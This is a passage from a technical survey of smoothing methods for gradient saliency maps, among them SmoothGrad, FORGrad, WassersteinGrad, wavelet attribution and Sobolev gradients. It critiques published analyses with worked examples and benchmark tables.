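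Now take two pixels and the score $S = \sin(10x_1) + \sin(40x_2)$. Both pixels can raise or lower the score by the same amount. At $x = (0, 0)$ the SmoothGrad values are:

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 10 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Second pixel | 40 | 29 | 5.4 | 0.01 |

The ranking flips at σ ≈ 0.043. Neither ranking is a mistake, since each map is the exact gradient of its own smoothed score.

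The effect is stronger for features that involve many pixels. For a ripple $\sin(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ lists the frequency in each pixel, the noise multiplies every derivative by $e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2\sigma^2/2}$. This factor shrinks as more pixels contribute to $\lVert w\rVert$. With σ = 0.1, the derivative of $\sin(10x_1)$ keeps 61% of its size. If the same ripple depends on the sum of 100 pixels, $\lVert w\rVert$ is 100 instead of 10 and the factor is $e^{-50}$, so the ripple vanishes from the map. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* analyses one pixel at a time, so it leaves out this effect.

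That paper, first presented in 2024, uses ResNet50 to illustrate the disagreement. Its SmoothGrad-Squared maps of the same ImageNet photographs differ clearly between noise levels. In its signed SmoothGrad maps, some pixels change sign as σ grows. The slope of the rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ also changes sign at $x = 0.031$, from −9 without noise to 0.89 with σ = 0.03. The paper warns that users may be tempted to adjust σ until the map shows what they expected to see.

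### Squared gradients follow a different formula

The paper's main analysis concerns SmoothGrad-Squared, the average of the squared derivatives. It gives this average, up to a constant, as

$$\int \omega^2\,|\hat S(\omega)|^2\,e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2}\,d\omega,$$

where $|\hat S(\omega)|^2$ is the strength of frequency $\omega$ in the class score. (The published version counts frequency in cycles, which changes the constants.) This would again be a band-pass filter, with its peak at about $0.71/\sigma$.

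A single ripple contradicts the formula. The average squared derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{2}\Big(1 + e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2}\cos 2\omega x\Big),$$

which approaches $\omega^2/2$ for fast ripples and keeps growing with $\omega$. Squaring makes every slope positive before the averaging starts, so steep rises and steep falls can no longer cancel. In the two-pixel example the squared map is (100, 1600) without noise and (57, 800) at σ = 0.1, and the second pixel stays ahead at every noise level.

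The error is in one step of the paper's appendix. If $p$ is the probability density of the noise, the average squared derivative is the total of $(\text{gradient} \times \sqrt p)^2$ over all noisy inputs. The appendix gives this expression correctly but then uses a result for the gradient *convolved* with $\sqrt p$. Multiplying and convolving give totals that agree only by coincidence. The published formula holds for a different quantity, found by averaging the gradient with Gaussian weights $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the noise, squaring the result, and adding it up over all possible inputs. The band-pass description therefore fits the other definition of SmoothGrad-Squared, the square of the average gradient.

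Squared maps can still reverse their pixel rankings as the noise level σ changes, but for another reason. Let $S = x_1^2 + 0.1x_2$ at $x = (0, 0)$. The squared map is $(4\sigma^2,\ 0.01)$, so the second pixel ranks higher below σ = 0.05 and the first ranks higher above it. The ranking reverses because more noise reaches places where the slope along $x_1$ is steeper, not because of a frequency band. The paper's claim that squared maps can reverse their rankings is therefore correct, although its proof relies on the faulty formula.

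This example also supports the paper's case for squaring. Plain SmoothGrad gives (0, 0.1) at every σ because the slopes on the two sides of $x_1 = 0$ cancel, so it misses the first pixel. In general, averaging over symmetric noise cancels the gradient of any part of the score that changes equally whether the same noise is added to the image or subtracted from it.

### A rule for σ, and an average over many

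The paper proposes choosing σ automatically, as the noise level whose filter best matches the frequencies in the class score. Nobody can compute those frequencies for a real network, so the rule instead uses the squared map. For each of many noise levels, it sums the map's squared values and multiplies the total by $\sigma^{5/2}$ to correct for the changing size of the filter. It then picks the σ with the largest product.

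The paper chooses the maximum noise level by measuring the classifier's uncertainty, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. Uncertainty should rise with noise. With ResNet50, it fell again beyond some point on ImageNet and levelled off on the food photographs of Food101. The paper sets the maximum, which it calls σ = 1, just before uncertainty stops rising. For this rule, it also fades out the photograph as it adds noise, instead of adding noise to the full image.

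Because the rule comes from the faulty formula, the paper's interpretation of its optimum is wrong. For a linear classifier, or for a fast ripple under added noise, the average squared derivative hardly depends on σ, so the product would keep growing and the rule would always select the largest noise level. The product can peak at a lower level only if the average squared gradient eventually shrinks faster than $\sigma^{-5/2}$. The rule may still find a useful noise level, but it responds to how quickly the gradients shrink as noise replaces the picture.

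SpectralLens, the paper's second proposal, averages the squared maps over noise levels drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which avoids picking a single σ. A companion map, ArgLens, records the σ at which each pixel's squared value is largest. In one of the paper's examples, the squared values on an animal's nose peak at a higher noise level than those on the rest of its head. The paper interprets this as a sign that the nose is a more stable feature for the network.

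The 2024 tests used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion scores below have margins of about ±0.01, and lower is better:

| | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, usual σ | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ from the rule | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

Both proposals helped the transformer considerably. On ResNet50, both scored worse than SmoothGrad-Squared with the usual noise of 10% of the pixel range. SpectralLens makes maps more repeatable because two people who use it will make the same choice of noise levels. But the paper chose the even spread over noise levels for simplicity, and averaging hides how the maps differ between noise levels without showing which map is right.

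### Stability against closeness to the raw gradient

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* describes a trade-off in choosing the noise level σ. More noise should make the map depend less on which photographs happened to be in the training set, but it should also move the map further from the raw gradient. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the raw gradient map, which is not the same as faithfulness to what the classifier relied on.

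For stability, the paper imagines replacing one training photograph and asks how much the map could change on average over the randomness of training. Its bound for SmoothGrad is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)},$$

where $c$ sets the size of the training steps and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change with the weights. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as $1/\sigma$, but that is accurate only if $\beta c$ is close to zero. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29%. For a ten-layer network, the smallest limit on $\beta$ that the paper's assumptions allow is 3,100. With that value and $c = 0.1$, doubling σ lowers the bound by about 0.2%.

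The theorem also covers a modified SmoothGrad, which shrinks any noisy image whose length exceeds a fixed limit. The modification matters because the bound falls towards zero as σ grows, but ordinary SmoothGrad returns a linear classifier's weights at every σ, so noise cannot make that map more stable.

The paper proves that the average distance between the smoothed and raw maps is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\Lambda$ depends on the network's weights. The proof needs a smooth activation function, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks. The two-pixel ReLU network from earlier, $x_1 + x_2 + 4\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, shows why. At (0.500, 0.501), the distance between its SmoothGrad map and its raw gradient is 2.67 with σ = 0.01 and only 2.82 with σ = 0.15.

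Both results are upper bounds, one on a map's instability and the other on its distance from the raw gradient, and the true values may be far lower. For a linear classifier, that distance is zero at every σ. The closeness bound is also very loose for photographs. With 150,528 pixel values and σ = 0.15, the factor $\sigma\sqrt m$ is 58. If the norm limit on each layer's weights is at least 1, the bound is at least 58 times the largest gradient length the paper allows, although two gradients can differ by at most twice that length.

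The paper's experiments are better evidence than the theorems. They used pairs of networks trained on separate halves of the data, with ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. As σ increased, the two networks' maps moved steadily closer together, and each smoothed map moved steadily further from its own raw gradient. However, the maps could have moved closer partly because averaging cancels slopes and makes the whole map fainter, and two faint maps are close together even if their patterns differ.

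Comparing the brightest pixels avoids this problem. For each ImageNet test photograph, the paper took the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each of the two maps and divided the number in common by the number in either. It did this for 512 photographs, with σ at 15% of the pixel range:

| Pair of networks | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, separate training data | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | 0.050 | 0.092 |
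| ResNet50 and the transformer Swin-T | 0.025 | 0.068 |

For the networks with separate training data, smoothing raised the number of shared pixels from roughly 57 to 109 out of the top 500. Two random sets of 500 pixels would share about five. Smoothing therefore made the maps more stable, but nearly four in five of the top pixels still differed.

The paper suggests choosing σ according to what the map is for. Someone investigating why one network misclassified a photograph needs to see that network's peculiarities, so σ should be low enough to keep the map close to the raw gradient. A higher σ is better for someone using networks to find which features of an eye scan reveal a disease, because they need a pattern that would still appear if the network were retrained.

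### The explanation gap

In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues defined an "explanation gap" to measure how far smoothing moves an attribution map from the original classifier's gradient. For a map that is the gradient of a surrogate, the gap is the squared distance between that gradient and the classifier's, summed over the data. A raw gradient map has a gap of zero.

For most attribution methods nobody has the surrogate in explicit form, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a stand-in: how much the method changes the map's expected frequency, the average rate at which its values alternate across the picture. They averaged over 1,000 images. The two small convolutional networks in the table differ in their activation function, and all values share one scale factor:

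| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, softplus | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad changed the ReLU network's maps about 20 times as much as the softplus network's maps, which had less fine detail to remove. It hardly changed the vision transformer's maps, which is consistent with DAVE's mosaic tests, where SmoothGrad had no effect on transformers.

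A large gap shows that a method has altered the map's texture, but a small gap is weak evidence of faithfulness, because very different maps can have the same expected frequency. The measure doesn't change when a map is shifted sideways. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a serious weakness for judging faithfulness, because a map moved thirty pixels off the dog and onto the grass would have a gap of about zero. The gap also doesn't show whether a method made the maps rougher or smoother. Guided Backpropagation made ResNet50's maps rougher, raising their expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.294, and the table lists this as a gap of 0.031.

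### Noisy pixels outside the valid range

SmoothGrad's noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. A black pixel, for example, falls below black in half of the noisy copies. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that with σ at 20% of the pixel range, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values in 1,000 ImageNet photographs were out of range, and every photograph was affected. They argue that these values are meaningless and account for some of the speckle that remains no matter how many copies one averages.

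Their correction, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{d_i}{2.24},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the pixel's value to black or white, whichever is nearer. The 2.24 comes from their recommended confidence level of 95%. As they write the formula, it is stricter than that, and noise pushes a value past the nearer end in only about 1.25% of copies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise at all.

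The amount of smoothing therefore depends on how bright the picture is. Handwritten digits in MNIST consist mostly of black and white pixels, so AdaptGrad should barely differ from the raw gradient there. The published scores are consistent with this. In a test of whether maps stay the same when all the data shift by a constant, the raw gradient scored 0.3483, AdaptGrad 0.3480 and SmoothGrad 0.3625. Zhou and colleagues conclude that AdaptGrad passes this test, but the result is weak evidence about the method if AdaptGrad hardly smoothed anything.

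Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly maps concentrate on a few pixels on ImageNet. For VGG16, the raw gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561, and the order was the same for Inception v3 and ResNet50. More concentrated maps are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful, and they report no insertion or deletion scores. They acknowledge that AdaptGrad may leave more of the original gradient's noise, because it uses the distance to the nearer end of the range even when the other end is much farther away.

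AdaptGrad also loses part of SmoothGrad's theoretical basis. Its noise levels depend on the photograph, so each photograph's map is the gradient of a different smoothed score, and the maps do not share a single surrogate classifier. Keeping every pixel within range does not make a noisy copy look like a photograph, since a picture full of static can consist entirely of valid grey levels and still be unlike anything in the training set.

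### When noise moves the bright spots

Pixelwise averaging works well if noise makes each spot in a map brighter or dimmer without moving it. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that noise often moves the spots, so averaging smears them. With max-pooling, noise moves spots a short distance when neighbouring values nearly tie. In transformers, noise can change which patches attend to which, and this may move the gradient much further.

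The evidence comes from a weather model that forecasts rain over France on a grid of points about 2.5 km apart. The attribution maps show how the forecast for Paris depends on high-altitude wind. At noise levels that raised the forecast error by less than 1%, the map's centre of mass moved 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points. When the model's own forecasts were fed back in for five steps, the shift reached about 115 km.

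A centre of mass can also move because noise adds faint speckle all over the map, even if no spot changes place. To trace the movement more directly, Essafouri and colleagues computed how to rearrange the clean map into the noisy one with the least movement. They found that importance moved from its original locations to places right beside them. This suggests that the spots shift, but the calculation describes every difference as movement, even if one spot fades and another brightens independently.

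WassersteinGrad replaces SmoothGrad's pixelwise average with one that averages positions. It takes the absolute values of each noisy copy's map and scales them to add up to one. It then finds the map that needs the least total rearrangement to match all of these maps, where each move counts as the amount of importance moved times the square of the distance. If one map has a single dot at pixel 10 and another has one at pixel 14, the pixelwise average has two half-strength dots, while the position-based average has one dot at pixel 12. In practice, the method uses an approximation that takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad.

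In one-step forecasts of 100 heavy-rain events from 2023, small input changes altered the pattern of the WassersteinGrad map about 21 times less than that of the SmoothGrad map. The gain in faithfulness was much smaller. In five-step forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 for faithfulness and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, with margins of about 0.017, so the two were effectively tied on this measure.

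Essafouri and colleagues did not test image classifiers, and they accept that pixelwise averaging has been effective on photographs. A storm shifted by a few kilometres is still the same storm, so a position in between makes sense. In a photograph, however, noise might move the map's highlight between a dog's left and right eyes. The pixelwise average would mark both eyes, while WassersteinGrad could mark the bridge of the nose, which neither noisy map had highlighted.

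## Filtering the gradient across neighbouring pixels

A filter across pixels needs only one gradient and adds very little computation to the single backward pass that produces it. The filter replaces each value in the map with a weighted average of the values around it, so it applies a smoothing prior that SmoothGrad does not use. Wróbel and colleagues and *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* also call averaging over altered images "low-pass", but that averaging weakens input-space frequencies, not spatial ones.

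### Blurs and cut-offs

A Gaussian blur gives a pixel at distance $d$ the weight $e^{-d^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ is the blur width in pixels, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. If the map is written as a sum of waves, the blur multiplies the height of a wave that repeats every $1/k$ pixels by about $e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 k^2}$. With $s = 1$, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95% of its height, a wave that repeats every 5 pixels keeps 45%, and the fastest possible wave, which repeats every 2 pixels, keeps about 1%.

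A Fourier cut-off is more abrupt. It splits the map into waves with a Fourier transform, deletes every wave above a chosen frequency, and adds the rest back together at full amplitude with the inverse transform. The drawback is ringing, in which ripples spread over the map. A single bright dot is a sum of waves of all frequencies, which cancel one another everywhere except at the dot. When the filter removes the high-frequency waves, the rest no longer cancel away from the dot.

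Take a row of 16 pixels that is zero except for one pixel with the value 16, and treat its ends as joined, as the Fourier transform does. The cut-off below keeps waves with at most two cycles per row. The Gaussian blur has $s = 1.3$, which gives nearly the same peak:

| Distance from the dot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier cut-off | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
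| Gaussian blur | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The cut-off produces a dip five pixels from the dot and a bump eight pixels away, although the original map is zero in both places. If the next step takes absolute values, both become faint rings that look important. A Gaussian blur has only positive weights, so it cannot produce these rings. But it weakens some slow waves that a cut-off would leave unchanged, and it lets a little fast variation through.

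### Before or after the absolute values

As with the stripes of the four-pixel classifier, blurring a row of +4, −4, +4, −4 before taking absolute values gives nearly zero, while taking absolute values first gives 4 everywhere. Taking absolute values moves the whole signal from frequency $k = 1/2$ to $k = 0$, which no low-pass filter removes.

The two orders answer different questions. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight that the blur centred on pixel $i$ gives to pixel $j$, blurring first gives

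$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}.$$

This is the rate at which the class score changes when a soft-edged patch around pixel $i$ gets brighter as a whole. Taking absolute values first gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}\right|,$$

which is the fastest the score could change if every pixel in the patch moved in whichever direction raised it. Both answers are right, and a caption that says only "smoothed saliency" doesn't reveal which one the map shows.

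Blurring the signed gradient before taking absolute values can erase edges. A feature that detects an edge often subtracts the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, so its gradient has opposite signs on the two sides, and a wide blur cancels them. Taking absolute values first keeps the edge but also turns the speckle into an even haze. If the gradient were pure random speckle with a standard deviation of 1, a signed blur with $s = 3$ would shrink the standard deviation to about 0.09, whereas taking absolute values first would produce a nearly uniform grey of 0.8.

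Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, tested gradient maps that took absolute values before averaging. They put handwritten digits on a background with one texture in its upper half and another in its lower half, and in the training data they tied one texture to one digit. Networks trained to outline and label the digits picked up this false cue. Hoyer and colleagues then averaged the absolute gradients over 16 by 16 blocks and measured how much of the importance outside the digit fell in the half with the tied texture. Even after this averaging, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. A method that searches for the smallest part of the background that must stay visible scored above 0.9. Nobody tried averaging the signed gradients first on this task, so the fault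 could lie in the gradients or in taking absolute values too early.

### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the fine pattern to pooling and strides, and in 2024 they proposed FORGrad, which applies a Fourier low-pass filter to the gradient before an attribution method turns it into a map. They chose one cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method and used it for every image. To choose it, they computed maps of 1,280 ImageNet photographs at many cut-offs and kept the one with the highest average "faithfulness", which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score.

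The cut-off ranges from 224 (no filtering) down to 0. Muzellec and colleagues give it in cycles per image, but a row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, so the values probably include both positive and negative frequencies. In one of their examples for gradient × image, the optimal cut-off is 10. The finest wave left in the gradient is then about 45 pixels long if the cut-off includes both signs, or 22 pixels if it is literally in cycles per image. At a cut-off of 5, the map became too diffuse to interpret.

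They then scored the maps on another 1,280 photographs. Each cell gives insertion minus deletion before and after filtering:

| | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × image | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
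| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

On ResNet50, filtering raised plain SmoothGrad to the level of the unfiltered squared and variance maps. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the class probability changes, had the best overall score, 0.41. However, it took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered raw gradient took less than one second. Filtering helped the vision transformer much less, except with SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to smoother gradients in a network without max-pooling.

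Nearly all of the improvement was in insertion scores. Across networks and methods, a statistical test gave strong evidence that filtering raised insertion scores (a Bayes factor of 11.3) but only weak evidence that it improved deletion scores (1.8). When missing pixels were filled with random noise instead of zeros, filtering the raw gradient on ResNet50 raised the insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 and made the deletion score slightly worse, 0.09 instead of 0.08. SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 with zeros to 0.03 with noise. One plausible reason filtering helps insertion more is that a classifier needs connected patches to recognise an object, while removing scattered pixels is enough to stop it recognising one.

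Muzellec and colleagues also compared filtering the gradient with filtering the finished map. For SmoothGrad, filtering the gradient scored 0.37 and filtering the map scored 0.32. Averaging and filtering are both linear, so their order cannot cause the gap. It must come from a nonlinear step, such as taking absolute values, or from a different cut-off. For the raw gradient, both scored 0.28, so the experiment does not show that filtering first is generally better.

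In gradient × image, multiplying by the image after filtering the gradient brings the photograph's fine detail back into the map. If the filtered gradient were perfectly even over a picket fence, the map would still show sharp pickets, but they would come from the photograph and not from the classifier's sensitivity. The same can happen with Integrated Gradients, which also ends with a multiplication.

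### Can the filtered gradient predict the score?

Muzellec and colleagues argue that the deleted frequencies are noise because the gradient predicts changes in the class score about as well without them. They changed an image by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and compared the true class score with the first-order prediction, once using the full gradient and once using the filtered one. Even after heavy filtering, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. It was much larger for the three controls, which were a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient and random noise.

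What this result means depends on the direction of $\varepsilon$, which they don't specify. The predicted change in the score is $\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. The same sum can run over frequencies instead of pixels, and a frequency that is absent from $\varepsilon$ then contributes nothing, however strong it is in the gradient. Take the gradient $(5, -3, 5, -3)$, which a strong filter reduces to its average, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$:

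| Change to the four pixels | True change in score | Prediction from the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) | 0.16 | 0 |

The filtered gradient is perfect for the smooth change and useless for the striped one, to which the classifier is four times as sensitive.

The controls give some evidence about what kind of change $\varepsilon$ was. Shuffling a gradient doesn't alter its sum, so if $\varepsilon$ had brightened every pixel equally, the shuffled control would have predicted as well as the original. Independent noise at every pixel is also unlikely, because a filter that keeps only the lowest frequencies would then predict about as badly as the zeros. The results look more like those of a change that varies gradually across the picture, such as a slight increase in contrast. If so, the test confirms that low frequencies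 predict the effect of low-frequency changes, but the paper's conclusion that the high frequencies are "non-informative" does not follow.

### Tuning the cut-off on the reported score

FORGrad sets its cut-off to maximise insertion minus deletion, the same score used for its main results. Testing on separate photographs rules out a cut-off that fits only the images used to choose it, though that risk was small with a single number to tune. But leaving the gradient unfiltered is one of the options, so the chosen cut-off can never score below the original gradient on the tuning images. Some gain was therefore likely whether or not the deleted detail was noise, and only the size of the gain is informative.

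The μFidelity score, which played no part in the tuning, did not improve. It sets random groups of pixels to a baseline value and correlates the fall in the classifier's output with the total importance that the map assigned to each group. On ResNet50 the raw gradient went from 0.40 to 0.39 and SmoothGrad from 0.45 to 0.44. Muzellec and colleagues respond that μFidelity favours fine-grained maps. To show this, they scored random maps with a single soft blob and random maps with the same values scattered over the image:

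| | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random scatter | 0.041 | 0.310 |

They are right about μFidelity, since a meaningless scatter gets most of the raw gradient's score. The control also shows that a smooth map gains nothing on insertion and deletion if it is in the wrong place. It doesn't show whether a blob in roughly the right place scores better than an equally well-placed scatter for reasons unrelated to what the classifier used. A blob at the centre of every photograph, where ImageNet objects tend to be, would have been a harder test.

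A later rerun found a smaller gain for the raw gradient than the 2024 tests did. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, applied FORGrad to gradient methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, starting the insertion test from a blurred image. The raw gradient's score rose from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. The paper labels these scores ResNet50, but the unfiltered ones exactly match its averages over ResNet50, ConvNeXt, VGG16 and ViT, so the filtered ones are probably averages too. In the 2024 tests, the average gain over the three networks was 0.06 for the raw gradient, about four times the rerun's 0.014, and 0.02 for Integrated Gradients, slightly below the rerun's 0.03.

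Møller and colleagues went beyond tuning on the score by training a second network to draw the maps. They rewarded it when the classifier still recognised the image from only the top-ranked pixels, with the number of pixels chosen at random each time. Its maps averaged 0.494 over the four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that methods with built-in smoothing, whose maps tend to be round and smeared, may suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but work less well for ViT and ConvNeXt, which cut the image into patches. That would fit FORGrad's weak effect on transformers, but they did not test this explanation separately.

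### Keeping the scales apart

One can also sort the gradient by scale and keep all of it, including the fine detail. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) does this with wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns that each have a size and a position. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as coefficients that describe a coarse version and layers of successively finer detail. The paper's Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each coefficient instead of each pixel.

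With the simplest wavelet, two neighbouring pixels become their average $a$ and half their difference $d$, so that $x_1 = a + d$ and $x_2 = a - d$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial d} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1} - \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_2}.$$

A gradient of $(4, -4)$ becomes 0 for the average and 8 for the difference. A blur would show only the 0, but WAM shows both values, so a viewer can see that the classifier responds to fine contrast at this spot and not to overall brightness.

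This rearranges the raw gradient without making it less erratic. Kasmi and colleagues note that the finest scales still fluctuate sharply, so they either average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, or integrate it from a blank reference image. Averaged over four networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, these two versions of their method, WAM, scored 0.386 and 0.373 for insertion minus deletion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.107 and ordinary SmoothGrad 0.009. On μFidelity, the two versions scored 0.213 and 0.171, both below SmoothGrad's 0.222.

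WAM's large lead on insertion may not come from a fair comparison, because Kasmi and colleagues extended the two tests to add and remove wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A few coarse coefficients can redraw the outline of a whole dog, while the same number of pixels gives only a few dots. It is also puzzling that switching to a different family of wavelets left the image scores identical to the eighth decimal place, since each family breaks the picture into different pieces. Their pointing test avoids the problem of units because it only checks whether the brightest spot falls on the right object. On ResNet, WAM hit the object in about 60% of cases, Grad-CAM in 48% and SmoothGrad in 43%. This is some independent evidence that WAM finds objects better, but there is much less evidence for the size of its lead in faithfulness.

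*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAMPE, which splits the frequencies of the image rather than those of the map. It builds on AttEXplore, which changes an image in small steps towards a wrong classification and credits each pixel with its change times the gradient along the way. At each step, FAMPE averages the gradient over 20 altered copies of the image. To make a copy, it multiplies the image's frequency components by random factors close to one, then scales the low frequencies by $\alpha$ and the high frequencies by $1 - \alpha$. It sets the boundary between low and high separately for each image, at the lowest frequency below which 90% of the spectral energy lies, excluding the average brightness.

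The best $\alpha$ was 0.8 for VGG16 and ViT-B/16, 0.7 for ResNet50, 0.4 for Inception v3 and 0.1 for MaxViT-T, a transformer that also contains convolutions. Yavari and colleagues point out that the last two do better with fast waves, which FORGrad's low-pass filter cannot emphasise. But the two methods filter different things. A low $\alpha$ means that gradients from copies with strong edges and textures score better, but it does not show that the fine detail in the finished map is correct.

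With the best fixed $\alpha$ for each network, FAMPE raised the average insertion score over AttEXplore from 0.403 to 0.425. Choosing $\alpha$ separately for every image, by trying 11 values and keeping the one with the best rough insertion score, raised it to 0.460 but took nearly three times as much computation. Yavari and colleagues also checked the maps against boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Compared with the fixed setting, the per-image choice improved insertion on all five networks, but it significantly improved location in only three of ten comparisons and made it worse in one. Location isn't a conclusive measure either, because a map can legitimately highlight something outside the box. They recommend checking any method tuned on insertion with an independent measure, which applies equally to FORGrad.

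### What a fixed filter loses

A fixed filter treats all variation at a given frequency alike, whether it comes from speckle or from a small object. Suppose a leash one pixel wide and a distant ball of 3 by 3 pixels both have the value 10 in a map, and a broad area of fur has the value 2. A Gaussian blur with $s = 4$ lowers the leash to 1.0 and the ball to 0.9 but leaves the middle of the fur at 2, so the fur ranks first. The leash becomes a faint band about nine pixels wide, most of it on grass that had no importance before.

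A narrower blur preserves more of the leash but also leaves more speckle. At $s = 1$, the leash has a value of 4 after blurring, twice that of the fur, but independent random speckle keeps 28% of its height, compared with 7% at $s = 4$. No width completely separates the leash from the speckle, because a thin line and random dots contain many of the same frequencies. Sobolev gradients also filter the signed gradient, and choosing their strength $\gamma$ involves the same trade-off.

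A filter with a strict cut-off removes everything above it, so two classifiers whose gradients differ only above the cut-off have identical filtered gradients, even if one relies on fine texture and the other ignores it. This would matter in a case that Kasmi and colleagues describe, where a classifier found a solar panel in one aerial photograph but missed the same panel in a cleaner photograph from another source. At 20 centimetres per pixel, the finest wavelet scale covers details of 20 to 40 centimetres. The map of the first photograph suggested that the classifier was relying on image noise at that scale. The second photograph lacked this noise. A low-pass filter would have made the first map easier to read, but it would also have removed this evidence of reliance on noise.

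## Sobolev gradients and smoothness as a prior

A Sobolev gradient smooths a map across neighbouring pixels, as a blur does, but it does so by redefining the gradient. Every gradient depends on how we measure the size of a change to the image, and the raw gradient map uses a measure that ignores which pixels are neighbours.

### Steepest by what measure?

If $g$ is the raw gradient and $v$ is a small change to the image, the class score changes by about $\sum_i g_i v_i$. Doubling $v$ doubles the change in score, so the steepest direction is only defined among image changes of equal size. The usual measure of size is $\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$, which comes from the ordinary inner product $\langle u, v\rangle = \sum_i u_i v_i$. Charpiat, Maurel and colleagues (2007), in *Generalized Gradients*, observed that most researchers who fitted outlines to objects in images used this inner product without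 saying so, and wrote about "the gradient" as though there were only one.

The Sobolev inner product adds the products of neighbour differences, with a weight $\gamma$:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_\gamma = \sum_i u_i v_i + \gamma \sum_i (u_{i+1}-u_i)(v_{i+1}-v_i).$$

For example, one change to a row of four pixels might brighten every pixel by 0.01, while another alternates between +0.01 and −0.01. Both have the same Euclidean norm, but in the Sobolev norm with $\gamma = 2$, the alternating change is 2.6 times as large.

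For any inner product, the gradient is the map $u$ for which $\langle u, v\rangle$ equals $\sum_i g_i v_i$ whatever the change $v$. With the ordinary inner product, that map is $g$ itself. To find it for the Sobolev inner product, collect everything that multiplies a given $v_i$. Each $v_i$ appears in two differences, one with each neighbour, so the condition becomes

$$u_i - \gamma\,(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1}) = g_i.$$

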